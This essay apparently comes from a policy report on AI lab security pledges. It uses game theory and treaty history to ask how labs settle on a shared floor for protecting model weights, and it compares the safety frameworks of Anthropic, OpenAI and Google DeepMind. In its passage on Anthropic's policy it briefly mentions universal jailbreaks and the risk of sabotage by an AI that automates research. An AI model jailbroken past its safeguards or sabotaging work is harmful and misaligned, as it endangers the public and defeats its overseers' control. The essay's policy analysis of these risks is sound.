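The two-lab game is pessimistic in assuming that each lab decides only once. Real labs deal with each other for years, so a lab that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated interaction can make a prisoner's dilemma look more like a Stag Hunt.

Suppose the labs play the dilemma with g = 8 every year. Each values next year's payoff at half of this year's, partly from impatience and partly because the race may be over by then. A lab can either skip the floor every year or follow a rule of meeting it until it discovers that its rival has skipped, then skipping forever. If both labs follow the rule, each gets 7 now, 3.5 next year, and so on, for a total of 14. The table shows what happens when a lab that always skips faces one that follows the rule, depending on how long the rule-following lab takes to find out.

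| Years of cheating before discovery | Total for the cheat | Total for the honest lab | Trust needed to follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 12 | −7.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 14 | −8.75 | Complete certainty |
| 4 | 15 | −9.4 | No level is enough |

If cheating is discovered after one year, it earns 8 and keeping the pledge earns 14, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Each further year of secrecy increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from staying honest. By the fourth year of secrecy, the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

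These results depend heavily on how patient the labs are. A lab that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's would keep the pledge with a trusted rival even if cheating stayed hidden for 19 years. A lab that values it at only 10 per cent would cheat even if discovery took just one year. Labs that expect the next year or two to settle who leads the industry are closer to the second case. Askell and colleagues similarly think that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. If the labs knew exactly when the last round would come, the threat of retaliation would fail altogether. Both would cheat in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Since they would cheat then anyway, the threat of retaliation couldn't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

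Retaliation is also awkward in security, because a lab that punishes its rival by dropping below the floor makes its own model easier to steal and puts the public at greater risk. It may not save much either. If the lab has already paid for shielded buildings and special hardware, it can save only on running costs, such as the time researchers lose to access restrictions. A lab that cheats may therefore doubt that its rival will retaliate.

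Mistakes could also end cooperation. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab wrongly concludes its rival has cheated. Under the rule above, cooperation would collapse after about 20 years on average, even if nobody ever broke the pledge. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is valuable because it keeps one error from starting a cycle of distrust. They also warn that a vague agreement may not make clear what counts as breaking it. Under a promise as loose as the one from 2023, a rival wouldn't know when to retaliate.

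### Secret lapses

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes how secrecy affects a closely related problem, in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each can "pace", keeping level with safety research, or race at full speed. The paper does not cover the protection of weights, but the temptation to gain a lead while a rival holds back is much the same.

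When the companies can see each other's progress at all times, the outcome depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is low, they race, and both prefer racing to pacing. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. If it is high, pacing is stable, but a race in which both companies always go at full speed is not.

One of the paper's illustrations falls in the middle range. Companies that start level and pace together earn 0.40 for each unit of initial profit, while companies that race earn about 0.345. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns only 0.340. The leader therefore does better by pacing than by racing only if its rival paces too.

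Fudenberg and Koh show that, within certain limits on the risk, the companies can keep pacing indefinitely whenever both prefer it to racing. Threatening to race forever after any departure is enough to sustain this. The temptation to cheat that defines a prisoner's dilemma is weak here, because a company can't build a lead before its rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company's progress stays secret until it releases a model, after a fixed delay. This brings back the temptation to race, because a company can race unseen and have a lead too large to close by the time its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, the companies keep pacing only if the delay is shorter than some maximum, which rises with the risk. With a constant level of risk and the profit figures from the same illustration, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 time units when the risk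 is 0.9, but only about 0.09 when the risk is 0.6, because the companies have less to lose from a race. If the risk is high enough, the companies keep pacing however long the delay is.

They conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But a security lapse would probably be harder to spot than a secret burst of development. A company that races in secret reveals its progress when it releases a better model, whereas the releases of a company that protects its weights poorly might look no different from anyone else's. Its rivals may learn of the lapse only after a theft, and perhaps not even then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and noted that some developers had made no public security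 commitments at all. Because rivals can observe so little, the threat of retaliation is a very weak deterrent.

Poor visibility can also keep careful companies from acting. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

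### Which game are the labs in?

Outsiders have reported weak security at leading labs, but this is consistent with either game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma skips an expensive floor whatever its rivals do, while a lab in an assurance game skips it if it doesn't trust them to adopt it too. Will DePue's complaint that AI leaders put speed ahead of security also fits both games.

The labels that researchers attach to AI problems do not settle the question either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. A security floor fits both categories, since it is a safe practice whose main drawback is lost speed. Officials in other industries have tended towards the prisoner's dilemma view. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind the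 seven US security regimes they studied believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. This finding covers only regulators' beliefs about those industries, which may differ from AI in how much a few months' lead is worth.

Better evidence would come from how a lab behaves when it knows its rivals are complying. If OpenAI learned from a trusted inspector that Anthropic and Google both met SL4, and then raised its own protection to match, that would be strong evidence of an assurance game. If it kept its weaker protection and released models sooner instead, that would suggest a dilemma. Nobody has run this test, because no inspector has published such findings. The labs' policies offer indirect evidence, since some make a lab's safeguards depend on what its competitors do.

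A lab's attitude to inspection would also help show which game it is in. Labs in either game might support a rule that inspects everyone and punishes violations. But a lab in an assurance game has an additional reason to volunteer for inspection before any penalty exists, because proof that it complies makes its rivals more willing to comply. That proof gains a lab nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, since its rival would break the pledge anyway. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is mild evidence of an assurance game. The evidence would be much stronger if the evaluators' work covered the protection of model weights, where an embarrassing finding would do the company more harm.

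Whether a security pledge is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game probably depends on the security level. A lab may meet much of SL2 and SL3 out of self-interest. SL4 costs far more, and as long as nobody can check compliance, a lab that skips it gains speed with little risk of discovery, so a pledge at that level is more likely a prisoner's dilemma. Quick and reliable checks could turn this into an assurance game, provided the labs expect to deal with each other for several more years.

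One lab may also be in an assurance game while another is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first would gain 4 by skipping the floor alone and the second would gain 8. The second lab will skip whatever the first does. The first would meet the floor if the second did, but it can predict that the second will skip, so it skips too. A lab that is desperate to catch up, or convinced that the next model will decide the race, could therefore undo an agreement that every other lab wanted to keep.

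## Why do shared minimums settle at the level the least willing lab accepts?

If a shared security floor takes effect only when every lab signs, a lab that dislikes a strict requirement can refuse until the others lower it. The group can therefore adopt no floor stricter than the strictest one its least willing member will sign. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem mostly in treaties, because governments can also refuse to join. Their work suggests that wide membership and strict requirements are hard to combine.

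### Five labs and one floor

Suppose five labs with similar models negotiate a floor, and each has a strictest level it would sign:

- Lab A: SL4
- Labs B and C: SL3
- Labs D and E: SL2

Only A would sign at SL4, and D and E would refuse SL3. SL2 is the strictest level that all five labs accept, so a unanimous agreement would settle there. A's willingness to go further doesn't change the result. Persuading D alone wouldn't change it, because E would still refuse.

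Requiring unanimity also gives labs a reason to bluff. D may claim that SL2 is its limit even if it would accept SL3, because it saves money if the others believe it. They can't easily test the claim without seeing D's costs and plans. Their best reply is for A, B and C to agree on SL3 without D. The example assumes that B and C would accept SL3 even while two rivals stay at SL2, which is harder than accepting it when everyone does.

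Suppose that thieves have a 50 per cent chance each year of stealing a lab's weights at SL2 and a 20 per cent chance at SL3, and that thefts at different labs are independent. These figures are invented for illustration. With all five labs at SL2, the chance that none loses its weights in a given year is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the chance of at least one theft is about 0.97.

| Outcome | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average number of thefts in a year |
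|---|---|---|
| All five labs at SL2 | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C at SL3, D and E at SL2 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| All five labs at SL3 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The smaller agreement prevents more than a third of the thefts, but at least one lab still loses a model in almost nine years out of ten. The average number of thefts matters more than the chance of at least one if each theft does additional harm, for example because different criminal groups take different models. The reverse is true if a single copy gives a hostile state everything it wants.

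By that measure, the last labs to sign are the most valuable. Moving one lab from SL2 to SL3 cuts the chance of a theft from 0.97 to 0.95 when the other four are at SL2, and from 0.80 to 0.67 when the other four are already at SL3. Holdouts therefore gain bargaining power as the other labs improve their security.

The smaller agreement looks even worse if the attacker can choose its target. Suppose one intelligence service has the resources for a single attempt and picks the easiest lab. Its chance of success is 0.5 as long as any lab remains at SL2, so raising the other labs to SL3 only shifts the attack to D or E. The chance falls to 0.2 only when all five labs reach SL3.

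### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

Economists call this last case a weakest-link good. An example is a sea wall around an island, where each household builds the stretch in front of its own house. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares such goods with two other kinds. One is the sum of everyone's contributions, which is how most economic theory had treated shared goods. The other is a "best-shot" good, where only the largest contribution counts, as when several labs try to invent the same tamper-proof chip and one success serves them all.

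Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less often, or by less, than theory predicts for an ordinary shared good. A household that neglects its stretch of a flood wall floods its own house, so it can't rely on its neighbours' work. Underprovision is worst for best-shot goods, because everyone can wait for someone else to provide them. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where participants chose one after another, and the results strongly supported them.

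This is fairly good news for a security floor, but only if labs want roughly the same thing. If all five labs were identical, the floor each wanted for itself would also be the best floor for the group, and none would gain by falling below it. But labs D and E prefer a lower floor than A does, because they value it less or because it costs them more. Since a security floor is a weakest-link good, their preference sets the level for everyone, even though they aren't cheating or exploiting anyone.

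Participants in an experiment also know the rules and the payoffs, while labs disagree about how likely theft is and how much it would hurt them. Even a floor that suits all five labs may be too low for the public, because the people a stolen model would harm don't take part in the bargaining.

Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, studied a version in which contributors have private information. They found that lowering the likely costs of even one contributor benefits all of them. This suggests that A might do more for its own safety by helping D than by adding another guard. A could share a tested design for a restricted server or pay for part of D's staff screening. This works best when D refuses a higher minimum because of cost. If D refuses because it wants its researchers to move quickly, such help won't persuade it. Either way,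 A may be reluctant to strengthen a competitor.

### Broad agreements and deep ones

Labs can end up with a weak floor even if none of them is unusually reluctant. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled environmental treaties that no outside authority can enforce and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction as a choice between broad but shallow treaties, in which many countries promise very little, and deep but narrow ones, in which a few countries promise a lot.

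Barrett (1998, *A Theory of International Cooperation*) explained the trade-off with a prisoner's dilemma among many countries. Members of an agreement can hold it together by threatening to abandon it if anyone leaves. But they will carry out the threat only if abandoning the agreement leaves them no worse off than continuing without the country that left. The threat becomes less believable as the agreement becomes more valuable.

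Suppose we apply his model to five identical labs. Meeting a floor costs each lab 3, and each lab that meets it provides a benefit of 0.7 to each of the five, including any that don't. If all five comply, each receives 3.5 at a cost of 3, a gain of 0.5. If one leaves, the other four would each receive 2.8 at a cost of 3, so they would stop complying too. The lab that left would then receive nothing, so all five stay.

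If the benefit is 2 instead, five complying labs each gain 7, which makes this a far better agreement. But if one lab leaves, the other four keep complying because they still gain 5 each, and the lab that left gains 8 without complying. Other labs leave for the same reason until only two remain. Neither of those gains by leaving, because the other would then stop complying too.

| Benefit each complying lab provides to every lab | Gain per lab if all five complied | Largest group that holds together | Gain per member of that group |
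|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Five labs | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Four labs | 0.6 |
| 2 | 7 | Two labs | 1 |

All five labs stay in an agreement only when they have little to gain from cooperating. Barrett showed that the same is true of treaties between countries, even if members always keep their promises, because a country can still decline to sign. Better inspections alone would therefore not get every lab to join a strict floor.

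This may not fully apply to companies. Barrett confined his conclusions to states and noted that firms can cooperate through contracts that courts will enforce. The labs haven't done this with their security pledges, so for now they resemble states in this respect. He also assumed identical countries in a prisoner's dilemma and asked only when full cooperation could last. Labs that share a weakest-link good, by contrast, would lose their own protection by leaving the agreement. A real security floor is probably somewhere between these cases, because a lab that leaves still benefits from its rivals' precautions but also makes a theft more likely.

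A broad, shallow agreement is sometimes the better choice. In a later paper on consensus treaties, Barrett argued that countries will often do better by choosing the best level that everybody will accept than by leaving some countries out. Much depends on what the excluded parties do. In the five-lab example, the three-lab deal was clearly better because D and E stayed at SL2 without an agreement. If they instead fell to SL1, where the yearly chance of theft is 90 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would be 0.995 under the three-lab deal and 0.97 with everyone at SL2. The average number of thefts would be nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.5 respectively.

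The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for a few dozen mostly rich countries, while nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each choose its own target. The Seoul commitments on AI resemble Paris in that each company sets its own risk thresholds, which allowed sixteen organisations on several continents to sign at once.

### When good compliance is a bad sign

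Every lab may keep its pledge only because the pledge was easy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this argument about treaties, against scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually comply without threat of punishment. These scholars concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that persuasion and technical help work better than sanctions.

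Downs and colleagues replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a neighbouring district, despite holding 75 per cent fewer rehearsals. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

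They therefore measure an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement needs stronger punishment, because members gain more by cheating. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent lasts if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasted forever, the deepest treaty the countries could sustain would cut tariffs by about 37 per cent.

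The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed but fits the argument fairly well. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, in line with what both sides already planned. Mediterranean governments agreed on a pollution plan by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and it was broken more often than any other arms control agreement. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements, such as the cuts to nuclear arsenals at the end of the Cold War, lasted without much enforcement. But they doubt those cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was collapsing.

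The 2023 promise on model weights was very hard to break, so it seems to have required little of the labs. An undemanding floor may still be useful, because its effect depends on what labs would otherwise do in future, and competition may tempt them to do less than they do today. A promise to keep SL2 changes nothing while every lab meets SL2 comfortably, but it could matter a great deal if one of them later wants to cut its security team to pay for computing power.

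### Does the Accord fit the pattern?

The Accord appears to contain only what all six companies could accept, as would be expected if the least willing signatory set the level. In the weeks before the signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development and outside evaluators with permanent access. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had urged the US government to set formal standards and establish a regulator. Meta opposed industry-wide coordination. The final document does not include a slowdown, permanent evaluators or a regulator.

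The Accord's wording is also cautious. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment pointed out, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers of control. They used "will" only for meeting regularly to establish standards. The committee can accept a company's promises only if it can verify, monitor and enforce them, and nothing in the Accord would pass that test. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies may define safety for themselves and face no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

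The Accord seems to require a little more than some signatories were already doing and almost nothing new from others. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post from AI Central, overstates this by arguing that every signatory already operated all four layers and that the Accord required less than any of them had publicly demanded. Meta had made no such demands, and the White House would hardly have needed to set a December deadline for hiring an independent auditor of internal controls if every company already had one. The companies also promised only to "aim" for a board committee by the end of January, which may mean that at least one of them found this part difficult.

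The White House was both host and party to the agreement, so the least willing participant may not have been a company. President Trump had rejected binding rules on AI, and his officials had failed to agree on an order for federal oversight. Companies that wanted a higher minimum may have settled for what the White House would sign.

Defenders of a low first step can point to the Accord's closing lines, which suggest that writing the four layers into law over time may make sense. Companies that have hired auditors and set up internal teams will find it cheaper to extend that work, and each deadline they meet gives rivals some reason to trust them. Trade agreements developed in roughly this way, with members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade cutting tariffs further and extending the rules to new subjects over several rounds of negotiation.

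But as Downs and colleagues point out, member countries also strengthened enforcement as they tightened trade rules. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When members founded the World Trade Organization, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe the stricter rules would have been impossible without this change.

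The record on model weights offers little evidence that low floors rise by themselves. Outside checking has increased since 2023, but the companies haven't extended it to weights.

### What could push a floor up

The most direct remedy is to go ahead without the reluctant labs. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that won't often need to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce a higher standard. They say they don't know whether this trade-off between breadth and strictness is real in practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying something similar with SAFA. The Information reported that they planned it without waiting for Meta. A small group works when its members own most of the models that thieves want and outsiders can't use their lower costs to overtake them. SAFA's founders may meet the first condition, but they will struggle with the second if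 Meta or xAI can release a comparable model sooner by spending less on security.

Tiers can keep reluctant labs in the agreement. A floor might require SL2 for ordinary models and SL3 for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. D and E could sign today if their models fell in the lower tier, and the requirement would tighten automatically as those models improved. Mitch and colleagues found that successful security regimes in other industries match their requirements to each firm's risk and capacity. Tiers work when labs differ mainly in how dangerous their models are, but they fail if a lab can choose its own tier, because a lab facing an expensive upgrade has an incentive to conclude that its model isn't dangerous yet. Negotiators may also weaken the requirement less visibly, by setting the threshold for the dangerous tier just above the best model of whichever lab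 objects.

Scheduled increases help when a lab objects to the date more than to the higher level itself. D might refuse SL3 this year but accept it in two years, after it has moved to a new data centre. Agreeing early also helps because labs don't yet know who will be ahead in two years, so they can't tell whom a strict rule will hurt. A schedule also reverses the effect of the veto. If all the labs must agree before the floor rises, D can block an increase by doing nothing, but if the increase is already in the agreement, D needs everyone else's consent to stop it. A lab can still leave on the day the higher level takes effect, so a schedule works only if leaving would harm the lab by then, perhaps because customers or insurers expect membership.

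Majority voting has the same limit. In the five-lab example, A, B and C could outvote D and E and raise the floor to SL3. But if D and E are free to leave, they will, which again leaves the three-lab group.

Leading companies sometimes want strict rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. A security team large enough for SL4, for example, is a greater burden on a small company. AI Central argues that the Accord's signatories could benefit this way, since they would already comply with any law based on rules they had written. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

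This motive can produce a high floor, but mostly through legislation, because a small lab can refuse to sign a voluntary rule that would hurt it. The motive also weakens at higher security levels. If the leading labs are at or just below SL3, an SL4 floor would slow their own researchers and force them to rebuild their systems, so they would gain less from imposing it. A company that wants a rule to be expensive also may not care much whether it stops thieves. It might prefer long paperwork, which large legal departments handle easily, to a limit on how many of its engineers can copy the weights.

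Customers can raise a floor without any lab's consent if enough of them refuse to buy from labs that fall below it. The federal government is the most promising such customer, because it cares about espionage in general and can make security a condition of sale. Mitch and colleagues considered a federal purchasing scheme that would do this, but it would bind only labs that want the contracts, and they warned that overly strict requirements might drive developers away.

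Private customers are less likely to help. A bank that uses a lab's model worries about its own data and systems, and a theft of the weights needn't expose either. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported in September 2026 that the European Central Bank had given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. That may lead banks to demand safer software, but they would ask a lab which people could copy its weights only if they also worried about criminals using stolen models. Even then, a bank might reasonably choose a cheaper supplier and hope that other customers would demand better security.

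### Does the weakest lab matter if its models lag?

The five-lab example assumed that every model was equally worth stealing. If thieves want only the best models, and A, B and C make them, the chance that at least one of these three labs loses its weights is 0.88 if all three are at SL2 and 0.49 if all three are at SL3, whatever D and E do. A three-lab agreement would then reduce the risk nearly as much as a five-lab agreement at the same level.

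Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that stealing a model from D or E does a quarter as much harm as stealing one from a leader. Moving the three leaders to SL3 then removes about 86 per cent of the harm that moving all five would remove, compared with 60 per cent if all the models were equally dangerous. A small group of leading labs therefore achieves much more of the possible reduction in harm when the other labs are well behind.

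But a lagging model can be dangerous. If a leading model can help someone attack a power grid this year, a lab twelve months behind may have a model that can do the same next year, and anyone who steals it can use it however far the leaders have advanced. The harm may be smaller by then if the grid's operators have used the leading model to find and fix their weaknesses. Criminals may also prefer an older, badly guarded model to a better one behind strong defences. A floor that exempts lagging labs should therefore base the exemption on what a model can do, not on how far it is behind the leader.

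The least willing lab may also be one of the strongest. Meta has enough money to train models at or near the frontier, and it has been among the most reluctant to accept common rules. If the lab that refuses SL3 has the best model, a spy has little reason to attack anyone else, and a smaller group of labs without it can't make up for its absence.

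## Do companies make their own security depend on what rivals do?

A lab that won't sign a strict common floor might still promise to raise its security once its rivals have raised theirs. In their published safety frameworks, Anthropic promises to do more if its rivals are careful, OpenAI reserves the right to do less if a rival is careless, and Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless every leading lab adopts them. These passages are some public evidence of whether the labs are in an assurance game, in which each would match the others, or in a prisoner's dilemma.

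### What the frameworks promise

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published examples. The wording of these frameworks matters more now because new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

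| Company | What calls for stronger protection | Security terms | Where rivals come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | "ASL-3" protections or better | Stricter duties if Anthropic leads or rivals are careful |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", with earlier checks below them | "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks | Benefit to society depends on wide adoption |
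| OpenAI | Serious capability in tracked areas, including biology and cybersecurity | Safeguards, with little on how reliable they must be | May adjust its requirements if a rival is careless |
| Meta | Critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | A set list of measures | Possibly through "uplift" |
| Microsoft | Significant "uplift" to weapons developers, among other abilities | References to existing security standards | Possibly through "uplift" |
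| xAI | Significant risks from frontier models such as Grok | "Rigorous safety and security at every stage of development" | No condition attached to that promise |

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a package of protections against misuse and theft. DeepMind's Security Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Those are roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to this level without a common agreement.

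OpenAI's terms are harder to compare. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Two security teams could therefore follow the same text and build very different defences.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) both use the idea of "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone trying to do harm. Uplift depends on what that person could do without the model. If a company counts rivals' models among the tools already available, a careless release by a rival reduces the measured uplift of the company's own next model. The company could then conclude that its model needs less protection, although the model would be just as dangerous if stolen. Anthropic guards against this in its threshold for novel weapons by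 suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI systems of 2023.

xAI (2026) makes its promise of "rigorous" security in the introduction to its framework. Like the 2023 White House promise, a phrase that general doesn't identify which attackers the company should be able to stop.

Anthropic's policy requires an independent reviewer to examine the company's full risk report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, another outsider reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an early outside review, covered automated research, not the protection of weights. The Accord's auditors don't have to examine weight security either.

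### Google DeepMind and the value of acting alone

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the safety and security of frontier models a global public good. It says the social value of some measures falls sharply if companies don't apply them broadly. If DeepMind adopted those measures, it would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

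The weakest-link argument, that one lab's security does little good if a rival's is weak, holds for a spy who wants any one frontier model. It is too pessimistic if several thieves each pursue a different lab. It also leaves out the private benefit DeepMind gets from protecting its own model from theft.

In the passage, DeepMind explains why it wants other developers to adopt similar protections, but it doesn't say it will lower its own if they don't. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier used much the same argument to ask all frontier developers to work towards common industry standards. A company could also use the argument to justify weak security, and readers couldn't tell from the passage which purpose it served.

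### OpenAI's permission to do less

OpenAI, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, went further in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI set four conditions for using it:

- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
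- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The permission makes most sense for misuse. If a rival sells a model that will explain to any customer how to make a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI's filters against the same question prevent less harm, because an attacker can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI might reasonably decide that the filters no longer prevent enough harm to justify turning away legitimate biologists.

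It fits weight security much less well. OpenAI can see what a rival has released, but it would struggle to confirm that the rival's security was poor. The third condition should also be difficult to meet, because a theft from a competitor doesn't make OpenAI's own weights less valuable, and a thief who already has the rival's model may still gain a great deal by stealing a better one from OpenAI.

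The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its protection, but the limit depends on the most careless company. If protection could be scored out of 100 and a rival scored 40, OpenAI could in principle drop from 90 to 41. If every lab adopted the same rule, they could all drop to just above the level of the worst one, though no lower. The main barrier to this is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. Several small reductions could each seem harmless even if their combined effect was not.

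OpenAI must still follow the law if it uses the permission. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. It could relax only those extra practices, which are also what a voluntary floor would consist of.

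### How Anthropic narrowed its security standard

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it made a promise that didn't depend on what rivals did. It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic described the promise the same way in the policy's May 2025 version.

Anthropic nonetheless changed what counted as adequate security in October 2024, when it replaced some specific requirements with more general ones. It also dropped a commitment to protect models at its lower level, ASL-2, against large-scale attacks and distillation, because those models hadn't reached potentially harmful capabilities.

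On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence, so it no longer covered, for example, a skilled engineer acting alone.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its concern about biological and chemical weapons was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one input that defeats the safeguards for many requests) than through theft. Because few employees could steal the model, Anthropic thought they didn't significantly affect this risk. Second, it thought the danger from models that automate AI research mostly involved sabotage by the AI itself and didn't generally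 depend on stolen weights.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than Anthropic's argument suggests. One employee who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it could fix a filter. Even a small group can still pose a significant risk. In a hypothetical case where 20 employees could steal the weights and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 per cent.

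Anthropic didn't justify the change by pointing to competitors. A company can therefore lower its security floor by revising its view of which attackers matter, even if its policy has no clause about rivals.

### What Anthropic promises alone

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the older policy presented some of those recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep on its own. The current version, from July 2026, keeps this separation.

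| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong case that neither misuse nor theft makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | The same case against well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
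| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and records of all critical development work | The same case against leading states, probably near SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

For the two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It promises to "resource and complete" security research projects on defending against the world's strongest attackers, but not to have solutions in place by the time the models exist.

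The recommended level of security also depends on which rivals accept common rules. Developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but labs inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", in Anthropic's words. An agreement could therefore make security cheaper as well as more widespread, though only if the labs trusted it enough to stop guarding against one another.

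Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months before its deadline, which shows that these targets can have some force. That goal concerned misuse, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a weight security target that delayed a model.

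Anthropic said it made the change because it sees a collective action problem in pausing alone. It added that a lab that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin listed the new version among several decisions that made him question what Anthropic stood for, because it abandoned promises to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He also cited Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agreed that they were costly but thought other considerations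 had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but it doesn't address Calvin's point, because a company that makes costly choices when it judges them worthwhile has not promised to make the next one. Rivals deciding whether to meet an expensive floor need to know what Anthropic is likely to do when the cost is high, and the old policy was a firmer basis for predicting that than the new one is.

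### Promises that depend on rivals

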